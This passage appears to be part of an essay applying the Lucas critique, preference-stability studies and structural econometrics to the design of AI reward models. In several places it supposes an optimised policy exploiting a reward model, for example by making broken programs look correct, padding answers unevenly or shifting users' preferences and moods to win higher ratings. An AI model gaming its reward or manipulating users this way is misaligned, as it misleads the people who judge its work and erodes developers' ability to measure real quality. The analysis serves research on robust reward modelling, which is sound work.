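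Broader values seem at least as stable as most of these preferences. A German study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed adults from their late twenties and found correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between surveys three and a half years apart.

### Stable rankings and stable levels

Correlations like these measure whether people keep their positions relative to each other, not whether each person's preferences stay at the same level. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) draws this distinction in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* and concludes that attitudes to risk are moderately stable but do change, contrary to the standard assumption in economics.

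To see why the distinction matters for reward models, suppose three users value a flattering opening, relative to a plain one, as follows.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average | Correlation with first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Later, if everyone warms to flattery | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Later, if users 1 and 3 swap tastes | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

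Most reward models pool many people's judgements, so they depend on the average preference. If everyone goes from disliking flattery to liking it, but users keep the same ranking by how much they like it, a reward model trained before the change will penalise flattery that users now like. If two users swap tastes, the old model is still right on average, although a personalised one would be wrong about both.

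For pooled reward models, Meier and Sprenger's finding that overall choices hardly changed is therefore more reassuring than their correlation of 0.5. A meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, also found only trivial differences between age groups in risk-taking, patience and generosity. But a change in the average that would look minor in most of these studies, such as ten percentage points, can still matter under optimisation. In the earlier example, evaluators chose flattering answers 55% of the time, and optimisation with β at 0.05 raised the share of such answers from 1% to 36%. If evaluators had chosen them 45% of the time, the share would have fallen to about 0.02%.

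### Which preferences might hold still

None of these studies involved people judging AI outputs, so applying them to reward models requires an argument. A preference for code that works is probably very stable, because people want a program for what it does, and neither their mood nor the wording of the question gives them much reason to prefer a broken one. Their preference for readable code may be less stable. If AI systems take over maintenance, fewer people will need to read the code, and people may value readability less. Stigler and Becker would call this a change in circumstances with the same tastes, but developers would still have to change the weight the reward model gives to readability.

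Preferences about tone seem much less likely to be stable. How friendly or formal an answer should be depends on the reader's mood, the occasion and what the reader is used to. Stigler and Becker's account of fashion suggests another reason. They thought people follow fashions to gain social distinction, which is scarce, so when one person gains it, others usually lose some. Someone might value a witty sign-off in an email because few other people have one. If a popular chatbot starts adding similar sign-offs to everyone's emails, the sign-off loses that value, even though the person wants to stand out as much as before. Optimisation would then have reduced the value of a text by making similar texts common.

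A preference can also be stable under some interventions and not others. The retest studies cover ordinary life, including lost income, illness and theft, and people's tastes may have held steady for years partly because nobody was trying very hard to change them. The studies provide little evidence about a policy that earns a higher reward by changing what users like. In Haavelmo's terms, a high retest correlation shows persistence but doesn't establish autonomy.

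In a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and urged them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion and three more after a stronger argument, while two refused. The new answers were more consistent, which may well have been an improvement, and gambles are an unfamiliar subject. Still, a single conversation changed preferences that had stayed the same under repeated questioning.

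### Making context part of the preference

One reply is that preferences look unstable only because the model leaves out context. If someone likes brief answers at work and chatty ones at home, a reward model given the user's location can represent both preferences as fixed. This works well when a few observable conditions account for most of the change in preferences.

Conditioning preferences on context requires more data as the list of conditions grows. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 contexts, so 100,000 comparisons would provide an average of fewer than 100 for each. A reward model can share information between contexts, but only by assuming that preferences are similar across them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a more basic limit in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. If every feature of a decision becomes part of the options, each option appears in only one decision, so past choices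 give no guidance about any other decision.

One proposal separates conditions of experience from conditions of choice by asking whether a condition would mean the same thing if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it is a condition of experience. The order in which a salesperson presents the cars affects only the choice. For a chatbot, a user's hunger could be a reason to recommend a different recipe, but the order in which an evaluator sees two recipes should not be. The distinction is harder to apply to a user who wants blunt criticism in the morning and reassurance at night. A reward model that recorded the time would predict both requests, but this would not settle which one an assistant should follow when planning the user's week. And if the policy can influence the context, it may get more reward by putting users into whichever state produces higher ratings.

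### Accepting some inconsistency

Bernheim and Rangel's solution is a welfare criterion that allows for conflicting choices. It ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available in any situation the analyst treats as relevant. Where choices conflict, the criterion leaves the two options unranked.

A student might be willing to sell the safer of two bets for $4 and the riskier one for $6, but pick the safer bet when offered both. If she acts on these prices, she prefers the riskier bet to $5 in cash, the cash to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one, so her choices between pairs form a cycle. If she is then offered all three and takes the safer bet, the criterion no longer ranks the cash above it, because she has chosen it with the cash available. The other two rankings remain, so the safer bet is the only option with nothing ranked above it.

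The same reasoning rules out circles in general. If several options each ranked above the next in a circle, a person offered only those options could not choose any of them, yet she must choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. When inconsistencies are small, their criterion gives nearly the same results as ordinary welfare economics.

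The drawback is that this criterion leaves many changes unranked. Suppose people value an answer at its accuracy plus d times its friendliness, and that d varies from 0.2 to 0.8 with the wording of the question. A change that adds 1 point of accuracy and removes 1 point of friendliness is an improvement for every d. If it adds only half a point of accuracy, its value ranges from +0.3 to −0.3, so the criterion doesn't rank it. Training needs a score for every output, and developers who used the lowest value across the range of d would get a very cautious policy. Persuasion makes the problem worse by widening that range, which leaves fewer clear improvements.

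Real evaluators also make random mistakes, so there are few outputs they never choose. Developers would have to replace "never" with something like "less than half the time in every context". Bernheim and Rangel allow judgements made under manipulation to be excluded. This could let developers rank more outputs, but they would need evidence beyond the choices themselves to decide which judgements to exclude.

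### Asking for considered judgement

Developers could instead aim for what people would prefer after they had time, information and a chance to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment came close to this for gambles. They gave 14 students long individual instructions, asked for every choice and price three times, reminded them of their earlier answers, and let them play the bets for real money. When students chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. The third experiment was small and differed from the first in several ways, but careful thought evidently did not remove the inconsistency.

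More pressure did change most students' minds. The argument that someone could exploit their answers persuaded three of them. For the student with prices of $4 and $6, an experimenter could sell her the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one she prefers, and buy that back for $4. She would be $2 poorer with no bet, and the experimenter could start again. This is a good reason to change one of her prices or her choice between the bets, but it doesn't determine which. The interviewer had also become more directive, so it is hard to tell how much the students were reflecting and how much they were giving in. An AI system that helped people to reflect would raise the same doubt, especially if it were rewarded for the conclusions they reached.

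Considered judgement therefore requires deciding which kinds of reflection count, and people's verdicts alone can't settle that, for much the same reason that they can't separate values from mistakes. It is also too slow for developers to collect 100,000 comparisons this carefully, but they could collect a few hundred and compare them with quick judgements of the same outputs. If the two differed a lot on tone but little on code, for example, that would indicate that a fixed reward is more likely to mislead on tone.

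## What happened when economists built structural models

Most of the structural models that economists built in response to Lucas treat tastes as fixed. In the decades since, some have predicted the effects of a new railway or a school subsidy very well, but those used in macroeconomics have often been no more stable than the equations they replaced.

### The Keynesians' reply

In the United States, inflation peaked at 12% in 1974 and above 14% in 1980, and unemployment reached 9% in 1975. Keynesian models from the late 1960s had implied that 4% inflation would keep unemployment at about 4%. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that the economists Lucas and Sargent were attacking mostly accepted the logic of the Lucas critique but denied that it explained the 1970s.

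Alan Blinder blamed unlucky supply shocks, especially in oil. He argued that the Phillips curve fitted well again once economists added oil prices, and he found no evidence that its coefficients on past inflation had shifted. Lawrence Klein simulated the Wharton model, a large model of the American economy that he had helped to build. A change in government spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein used another large model to estimate what had caused forecasting errors, and ranked changes in the government's policy regime among the minor causes. Klein's and Eckstein's simulations are weak evidence because they relied on the kind of model that Lucas was criticising, whereas Blinder tested more directly whether the coefficients had shifted.

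A developer whose reward model stops predicting ratings faces a similar question. Evaluators may have learned something that changed how they rate, or users may have started asking for different things. Only the first requires modelling evaluators' beliefs. Economists could not rerun the 1970s without the oil shock, so the developer, who can give the old prompts to the new policy, is much better placed to find out which happened.

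The Keynesians also disliked rational expectations as a solution. Franco Modigliani had "no objection of principle" to modelling how people react to government policy, but thought it absurd to assume that everyone believed the same monetary theory. Klein wanted to survey people repeatedly about their expectations and put the answers into the model. Developers could similarly ask evaluators how often they think a polished program hides a bug. But their answers might be inaccurate. In the Kenyan phone experiment, people badly underestimated how much harder some behaviours were to fake than others.

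Christopher Sims raised different objections. Builders of large models separated demand from supply by assuming that many variables had no direct effect in particular equations. In 1980 Sims called these assumptions "incredible", meaning that nobody had good reason to believe them. He proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from past values of all the variables. In 1982 he added that permanent changes of rule, like those in Lucas's examples, are rare, and that people already allow for a range of possible rules because they know government policy varies. Chatbot users may likewise expect regular updates and allow in advance for some of a chatbot's new habits, but probably not for a habit that optimisation has selected because users fail to notice it.

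### Testing for stability

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested the Lucas critique. They used American data from 1966 to 1997 to compare small models of inflation and the output gap, which is output relative to the economy's capacity. One backward-looking model predicted both variables from past data. Another came from a theory in which households and firms plan ahead with rational expectations, and a third added persistent shocks to that theory. If the structural approach worked, the forward-looking models should have stayed more stable than the backward-looking one when the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates in October 1979.

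| | Backward-looking | Forward-looking | Forward-looking, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted and actual inflation, 1966–79 | 0.80 | −0.75 | 0.59 |
| The same, 1979–97 | 0.93 | −0.90 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual output gap, 1966–79 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| The same, 1979–97 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Probability of so large a shift if the parameters were stable | 0.35 | below 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

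The researchers estimated the models in the first four rows using only data up to 1979. Both forward-looking models showed a clear break, but the backward-looking model did not, and it fitted far better.

The result is weaker evidence against forward-looking models than it seems. The simple forward-looking model failed only because average inflation and output had shifted, although it fitted so badly that a change in its other parameters would have been hard to detect. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date, they also found one in the backward-looking model, in 1983, with a p-value of about 0.02. They concluded that no model is strictly invariant and that economists should test every model before using it to evaluate government policy.

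A theory of evaluators' beliefs would therefore not be enough to make a reward model stable, and developers would have to test a model built on such a theory against an ordinary reward model on a new policy's outputs. But ordinary reward models are not necessarily the safer choice. Optimisation tends to find the conditions under which a reward model fails, whereas the Federal Reserve was not searching for conditions under which the backward-looking equations would fail.

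### Why reduced forms can look stable

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction. People looked ahead, had rational expectations and recognised a new interest-rate rule immediately. Halfway through each 240-quarter simulation, the central bank switched from a rule like the Federal Reserve's earlier one to one like its later rule. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested whether its coefficients had changed.

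At the usual 5% level, such a test finds a break 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the 18 cases where the coefficients had changed, it typically found a break about 6% of the time, and never more than 16%. Even when Rudebusch made output about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate was 45%. The test found so few breaks mainly because the coefficients hardly moved. In a modestly forward-looking economy, the coefficients on past inflation summed to between 0.95 and 0.99 under all six rules he tried. Rudebusch warned that a model this stable under past changes might still be unsuitable for a rule outside historical experience.

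Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, showed that even large changes in how variables affect each other can escape detection. He simulated two variables that each depended on past values of both. Halfway through 120 observations, he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients but left both averages at zero. Tests found the break less than 25% of the time, even when applied at the right date. Most of the estimated effects of a shock had changed sign, so a forecast of how the system would respond to an intervention would have been badly wrong. Hendry argued that economic forecasts usually fail because averages shift, which is easy to detect, and that such failures are therefore poor evidence for the Lucas critique.

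Uneven padding has the same feature, since it makes the scores much less accurate without changing the average score or average quality. A developer who monitored only averages would notice uniform padding but miss uneven padding. However, developers can compare scores with careful judgements answer by answer, and can collect thousands of judgements in the time an economist waits for one more quarter of data, so low statistical power should be a smaller problem for them. Rudebusch's warning applies more directly, because a reward model that has stayed accurate through several mild updates may still fail under harder optimisation.

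### Tastes that appear to drift

Economists later developed larger structural models, dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms make the best plans they can under explicit constraints. Many central banks now use them. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let the parameters of such a model change over time, and found drift in those that describe how often firms change prices and how slowly consumption and investment adjust. They could let only one parameter vary at a time, so some of this drift may have come from changes in another. Atsushi Inoue and Barbara Rossi found further instability with a formal test on data from 1959 to 2004.

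Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, tested whether the drift would have mattered by imagining officials in the 1970s who used a modern DSGE model and re-estimated it each year. With data up to 1967, the model implied that an interest-rate cut would raise output by about twice as much as inflation in the first year, and by about 2.5 times as much over three years. With data up to 1973, after a large monetary expansion, the ratios had fallen to about 1 and 1.4. The slope of a simple Phillips curve fell in much the same way, so officials with the modern model could have made the same mistake.

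Much of the change came from parameters that were supposed to be deep. The estimated strength of consumers' habits rose from 0.47 in the sample ending in 1970 to 0.75 in the one ending in 1973, and the estimated average time between wage changes fell from about six quarters to four. The two samples share 23 years of data and differ by only three, so the estimates may also have been too sensitive to small changes in the data. Hurtado does not claim to have proved that the monetary expansion caused the shift.

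Estimates of people's tastes in a structural model can also change when nobody's tastes have changed. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy of many different households and fitted a model with a single representative household. The estimated taste parameters changed when government policy did, and basing policy on the model could be harmful. Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi found a similar shift in a model that misdescribed how firms set prices, but basing policy on that model did little harm.

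Reward models that pool evaluators could mislead developers in the same way. Suppose half the evaluators ignore friendliness and the other half value each unit of it at 2 points. When two answers differ by one unit, 69% of evaluators choose the friendlier one. Under Bradley–Terry, that implies an average value of 0.80 points per unit. When the answers differ by four units, 75% choose the friendlier one, which implies only 0.27 points per unit. If optimisation made large differences more common, evaluators would seem to value friendliness less than before. Economists usually had only national totals, but developers often know who made each judgement and can model the two groups separately.

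### Experiments or structure

Microeconomists have data on individuals and can sometimes run experiments, so they disputed for years whether they needed structural models. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become more credible because of better research design, meaning randomised trials and natural events that resemble them. They complained that structural studies of competition between firms relied on assumptions that few people checked against real events. Michael Keane replied that experimental estimates also depend on assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated, and that researchers can't infer the effect of one programme from the measured effect of a different one alone.

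John Rust, whose own work on bus engines was structural, was more guarded in 2014. He agreed that economists should use theory, but pointed out that realistic models are often too large to solve, that many theories can explain the same behaviour, and that some theories allow several outcomes without predicting which one will occur.

An AI developer taking the experimental approach would give two policies to randomly chosen users and compare the results. This needs no theory of preferences, but the results apply only to those two policies, those users and the length of the trial. Keane's argument is weaker here than in economics, because a developer can often train a new policy and try it, while a government can't build a railway just to find out who would use it. The argument is stronger where a trial would be dangerous or the harm would take years to appear.

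### Forecasts checked against events

In the early 1970s, when the San Francisco area was opening a rail system called BART, McFadden and his colleagues predicted how many commuters would use it. They based their prediction on a logit model fitted to commuters' choices among existing ways to travel. They forecast 6.3% of commuters, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual share was 6.2%. McFadden later acknowledged that this accuracy was partly luck, given the uncertainty in the estimates.

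The BART forecast is the best case for a structural reward model, since its formula is essentially Bradley–Terry and it concerned an option nobody had yet chosen. But minutes and fares mean the same thing on a train as on a bus. BART did not make long journeys look short, whereas a policy may learn to make a broken program look correct.

In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a test of a structural model against a randomised experiment. The Mexican programme PROGRESA paid poor families whose children attended school, and the government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages. Todd and Wolpin estimated their model using only data from before the payments began. They treated a payment for attending school much like a fall in the wages a child gives up by attending, just as Marschak's unprecedented tax worked through the price. Their model's predictions broadly matched the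 experimental results. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago later found that the payments affected attendance more than an equal change in wages would, so the assumption was not exact.

Developers could run the same kind of test by fitting a structural reward model only to the reference policy's outputs, then using it to predict careful judgements of the optimised policy's outputs. This would be a much harder test than ordinary held-out accuracy. However, developers would lack the common unit that economists had. Payments and wages are both money, but there is no known way to express the value of a compliment in terms of accuracy.

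Simulations of mergers have a worse record. Craig Peters (2006) studied five American airline mergers from the 1980s. He estimated passengers' preferences from data from before each merger, assumed that every airline would set its most profitable fares given its rivals' fares, and calculated how much fares would rise.

| Merger | Predicted rise in fares | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Continental and People Express | 6.4% | 29.4% |
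| USAir and Piedmont | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| TWA and Ozark | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Delta and Western | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Northwest and Republic | 19.8% | 7.2% |

The average predicted fare increase was reasonable, at 13.5% against an actual 16.9%, but the model did not correctly predict which mergers would raise fares most. Peters attributed much of the error to the airlines' costs or how fiercely they competed, and less to passengers' preferences. A structural reward model could fail in the same way if it described people's values correctly but mispredicted how the policy would respond to the score. However, developers have the advantage of being able to sample that response.

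### Do economic models transfer better than black boxes?

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared two theories of choice under risk with two flexible prediction methods, random forests and kernel regression. Each had to predict the guaranteed sum that a person would consider as good as a given lottery. When fitted and tested on the same group of people, the flexible methods were slightly better for most groups. The researchers then fitted all four to some groups and tested them on others.

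They divided each error by roughly the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve on the new group. For cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, the 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62. For the random forest, they were 1.02 and 6.42. The random forest could do just as well in a new setting, but its bad cases were much worse.

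The theories did better than flexible methods mainly because they were better at handling new lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the gap nearly disappeared, so learning the quirks of particular groups was not the main reason flexible methods did worse. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also cites a 2019 study in which structural models gave better advice than black-box methods about cash payments like Mexico's in new settings, but adds that economists need more evidence of this kind.

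This is encouraging for structural reward models because optimisation mainly changes the outputs, just as new lotteries change the options. But a simple lottery consists of a few numbers, and economists have spent decades on theories about them, while nobody has a comparable theory of what makes an essay good. The study's statistical guarantees also assume that new settings are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones, or a similar one, whereas training selects an optimised policy's outputs for high scores.

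### Can a transformer learn the structure?

If flexible methods fail mainly on unfamiliar cases, a sufficiently good one might learn the structure for itself. *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* describes how Alex Imas and Arpit Gupta tried this by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on data from a simulated economy. *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?* reports that the transformer, when given the economy's parameters and shocks, tracked output, inflation and interest rates almost perfectly, with about a tenth of the error of standard vector autoregressions. When it predicted the effects of an interest-rate surprise, it got the direction right and the size roughly right, but the predicted path overshot and oscillated too much.

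*DSGE as a Structured World Model* put learned models through harder tests. They matched simulated economies under familiar conditions, but after shocks of five standard deviations their errors rose to as much as 40 times the usual level, and the most flexible models tended to do worst. Training the same models on an equal amount of data that included rare conditions and new government rules roughly halved the errors after large shocks, and cut errors by a factor of 10 to 280 where a new rule took the economy into unfamiliar conditions. Penalising the learned models for violating economic theory did not close the gap.

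*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) takes a related approach. It trains a transformer on both simulated and real data, which made its forecasts of the range of possible outcomes more reliable than those of standard linear methods. *Economic World Model* (2026), by contrast, keeps an explicit economic model because learning how an economy evolves from data alone "remains difficult".

These results suggest that developers may not need to write down a structural model if they can train an ordinary reward model on a wide enough range of outputs, including those of policies optimised against earlier reward models. However, these outputs are difficult to label correctly. A simulated economy supplies the correct outcome under any conditions, including ones that have never occurred, but no simulator does this for human values. People would therefore have to judge the outputs most likely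 to mislead them.

### Estimating only what the decision needs

The disputes so far are mostly about complete models, but under Marschak's Maxim, economists estimate only the combinations of parameters needed for a decision. They now often call these combinations sufficient statistics and can sometimes measure them with an experiment.

In the wheat market, the 12.5% tax created a gap of 3 between what buyers paid and what farmers received, and reduced the quantity by 4. The loss to buyers and farmers beyond what the government collects is half of 3 × 4, or 6. An official who has tried the tax can calculate this loss without knowing how much of the fall in quantity was due to buyers and how much to farmers. To work out the effect of irrigation, the official would again need the separate demand and supply equations.

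An AI developer deciding whether to optimise a little further needs to know whether true value is still rising. Finding out takes careful judgements of outputs from two nearby policies. In the earlier example, where the reference policy writes a polished but broken answer 1% of the time, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises average true value from 0.52 to 0.64. The developer could not predict from those two values that lowering β again to 0.25 would reduce true value to 0.35. A sufficient statistic is much easier to estimate than a full set of preferences, but the developer has to measure it again after each step.

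### Using past surprises to evaluate a new rule

In 2023 Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed how to evaluate an untried policy rule without a complete structural model. In many macroeconomic models, people respond to the interest rates they expect, not to the rule that produces them. If policy surprises under the old rule lead people to expect the same interest rates as a new rule would, they should respond in the same way. Economists can therefore measure the effects of past surprises and combine them to estimate the effects of the new rule.

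Suppose an oil shock raises both inflation and interest rates, and a central bank wants to know what would happen if it raised rates by one point for every extra point of inflation. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Effect, in percentage points | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
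| Surprise one-point rise this year | +1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Announcement today of a half-point rise next year | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

In the last row, the interest rate rises exactly as much as inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. The bank announces both changes at the start, so nobody is surprised in the second year.

The method still rests on assumptions, which several papers from 2026 state explicitly. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* assumes that effects are proportional and additive, and that people's decision rules stay the same apart from changes in the expected path. The second assumption fails for Lucas's baker, who responds less to a given rise in the price of bread if a new rule makes inflation more erratic, even if average inflation is unchanged.

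Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, add that the measured surprises must be varied enough to reproduce every path the government might choose. Otherwise economists can find only the best of the paths they can reproduce. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) discusses two model economies that generate the same data under one interest-rate rule but behave differently once the central bank stops responding to output. Economists could not distinguish the two using data from the old rule alone.

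Noise in the measured effects can also make a government intervene too much. Suppose a government wants to raise some outcome by 1, and each unit of intervention truly raises it by 0.5. If the government estimates the effect at 0.1 by chance, it will intervene by 1/0.1 = 10 units, and the outcome will rise by 5 instead of 1. The cautious rule that Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend sets the intervention to the estimate divided by the sum of its square and its variance. With a standard error of 0.25, the intervention is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.0625), or about 1.4 units, and the outcome rises by about 0.7.

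They prove that when a government has several targets, the only rule with the best worst-case guarantee is to do nothing. They still recommend the cautious rule, because it uses good evidence and, with a single instrument, its worst-case expected loss is at most about 10% above the minimum. In simulations by Kitagawa and Martinalli, for at least 95% of the parameter values they drew, a rule that allowed for uncertainty had a lower expected loss than one that plugged in the estimates.

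An AI developer could copy the method by making small changes to a reward, one at a time, measuring how each affects carefully judged quality, and adding up the effects to forecast the effect of a new combination. This should work best for modest changes to features the developer has already varied. It would be less reliable for hard optimisation, because effects on a policy may not add up. In the formatting experiments, one incentive changed sign during training. If evaluators who judge by appearances noticed that padding had become more uneven, they would also break the second condition, for the same reason as the baker.
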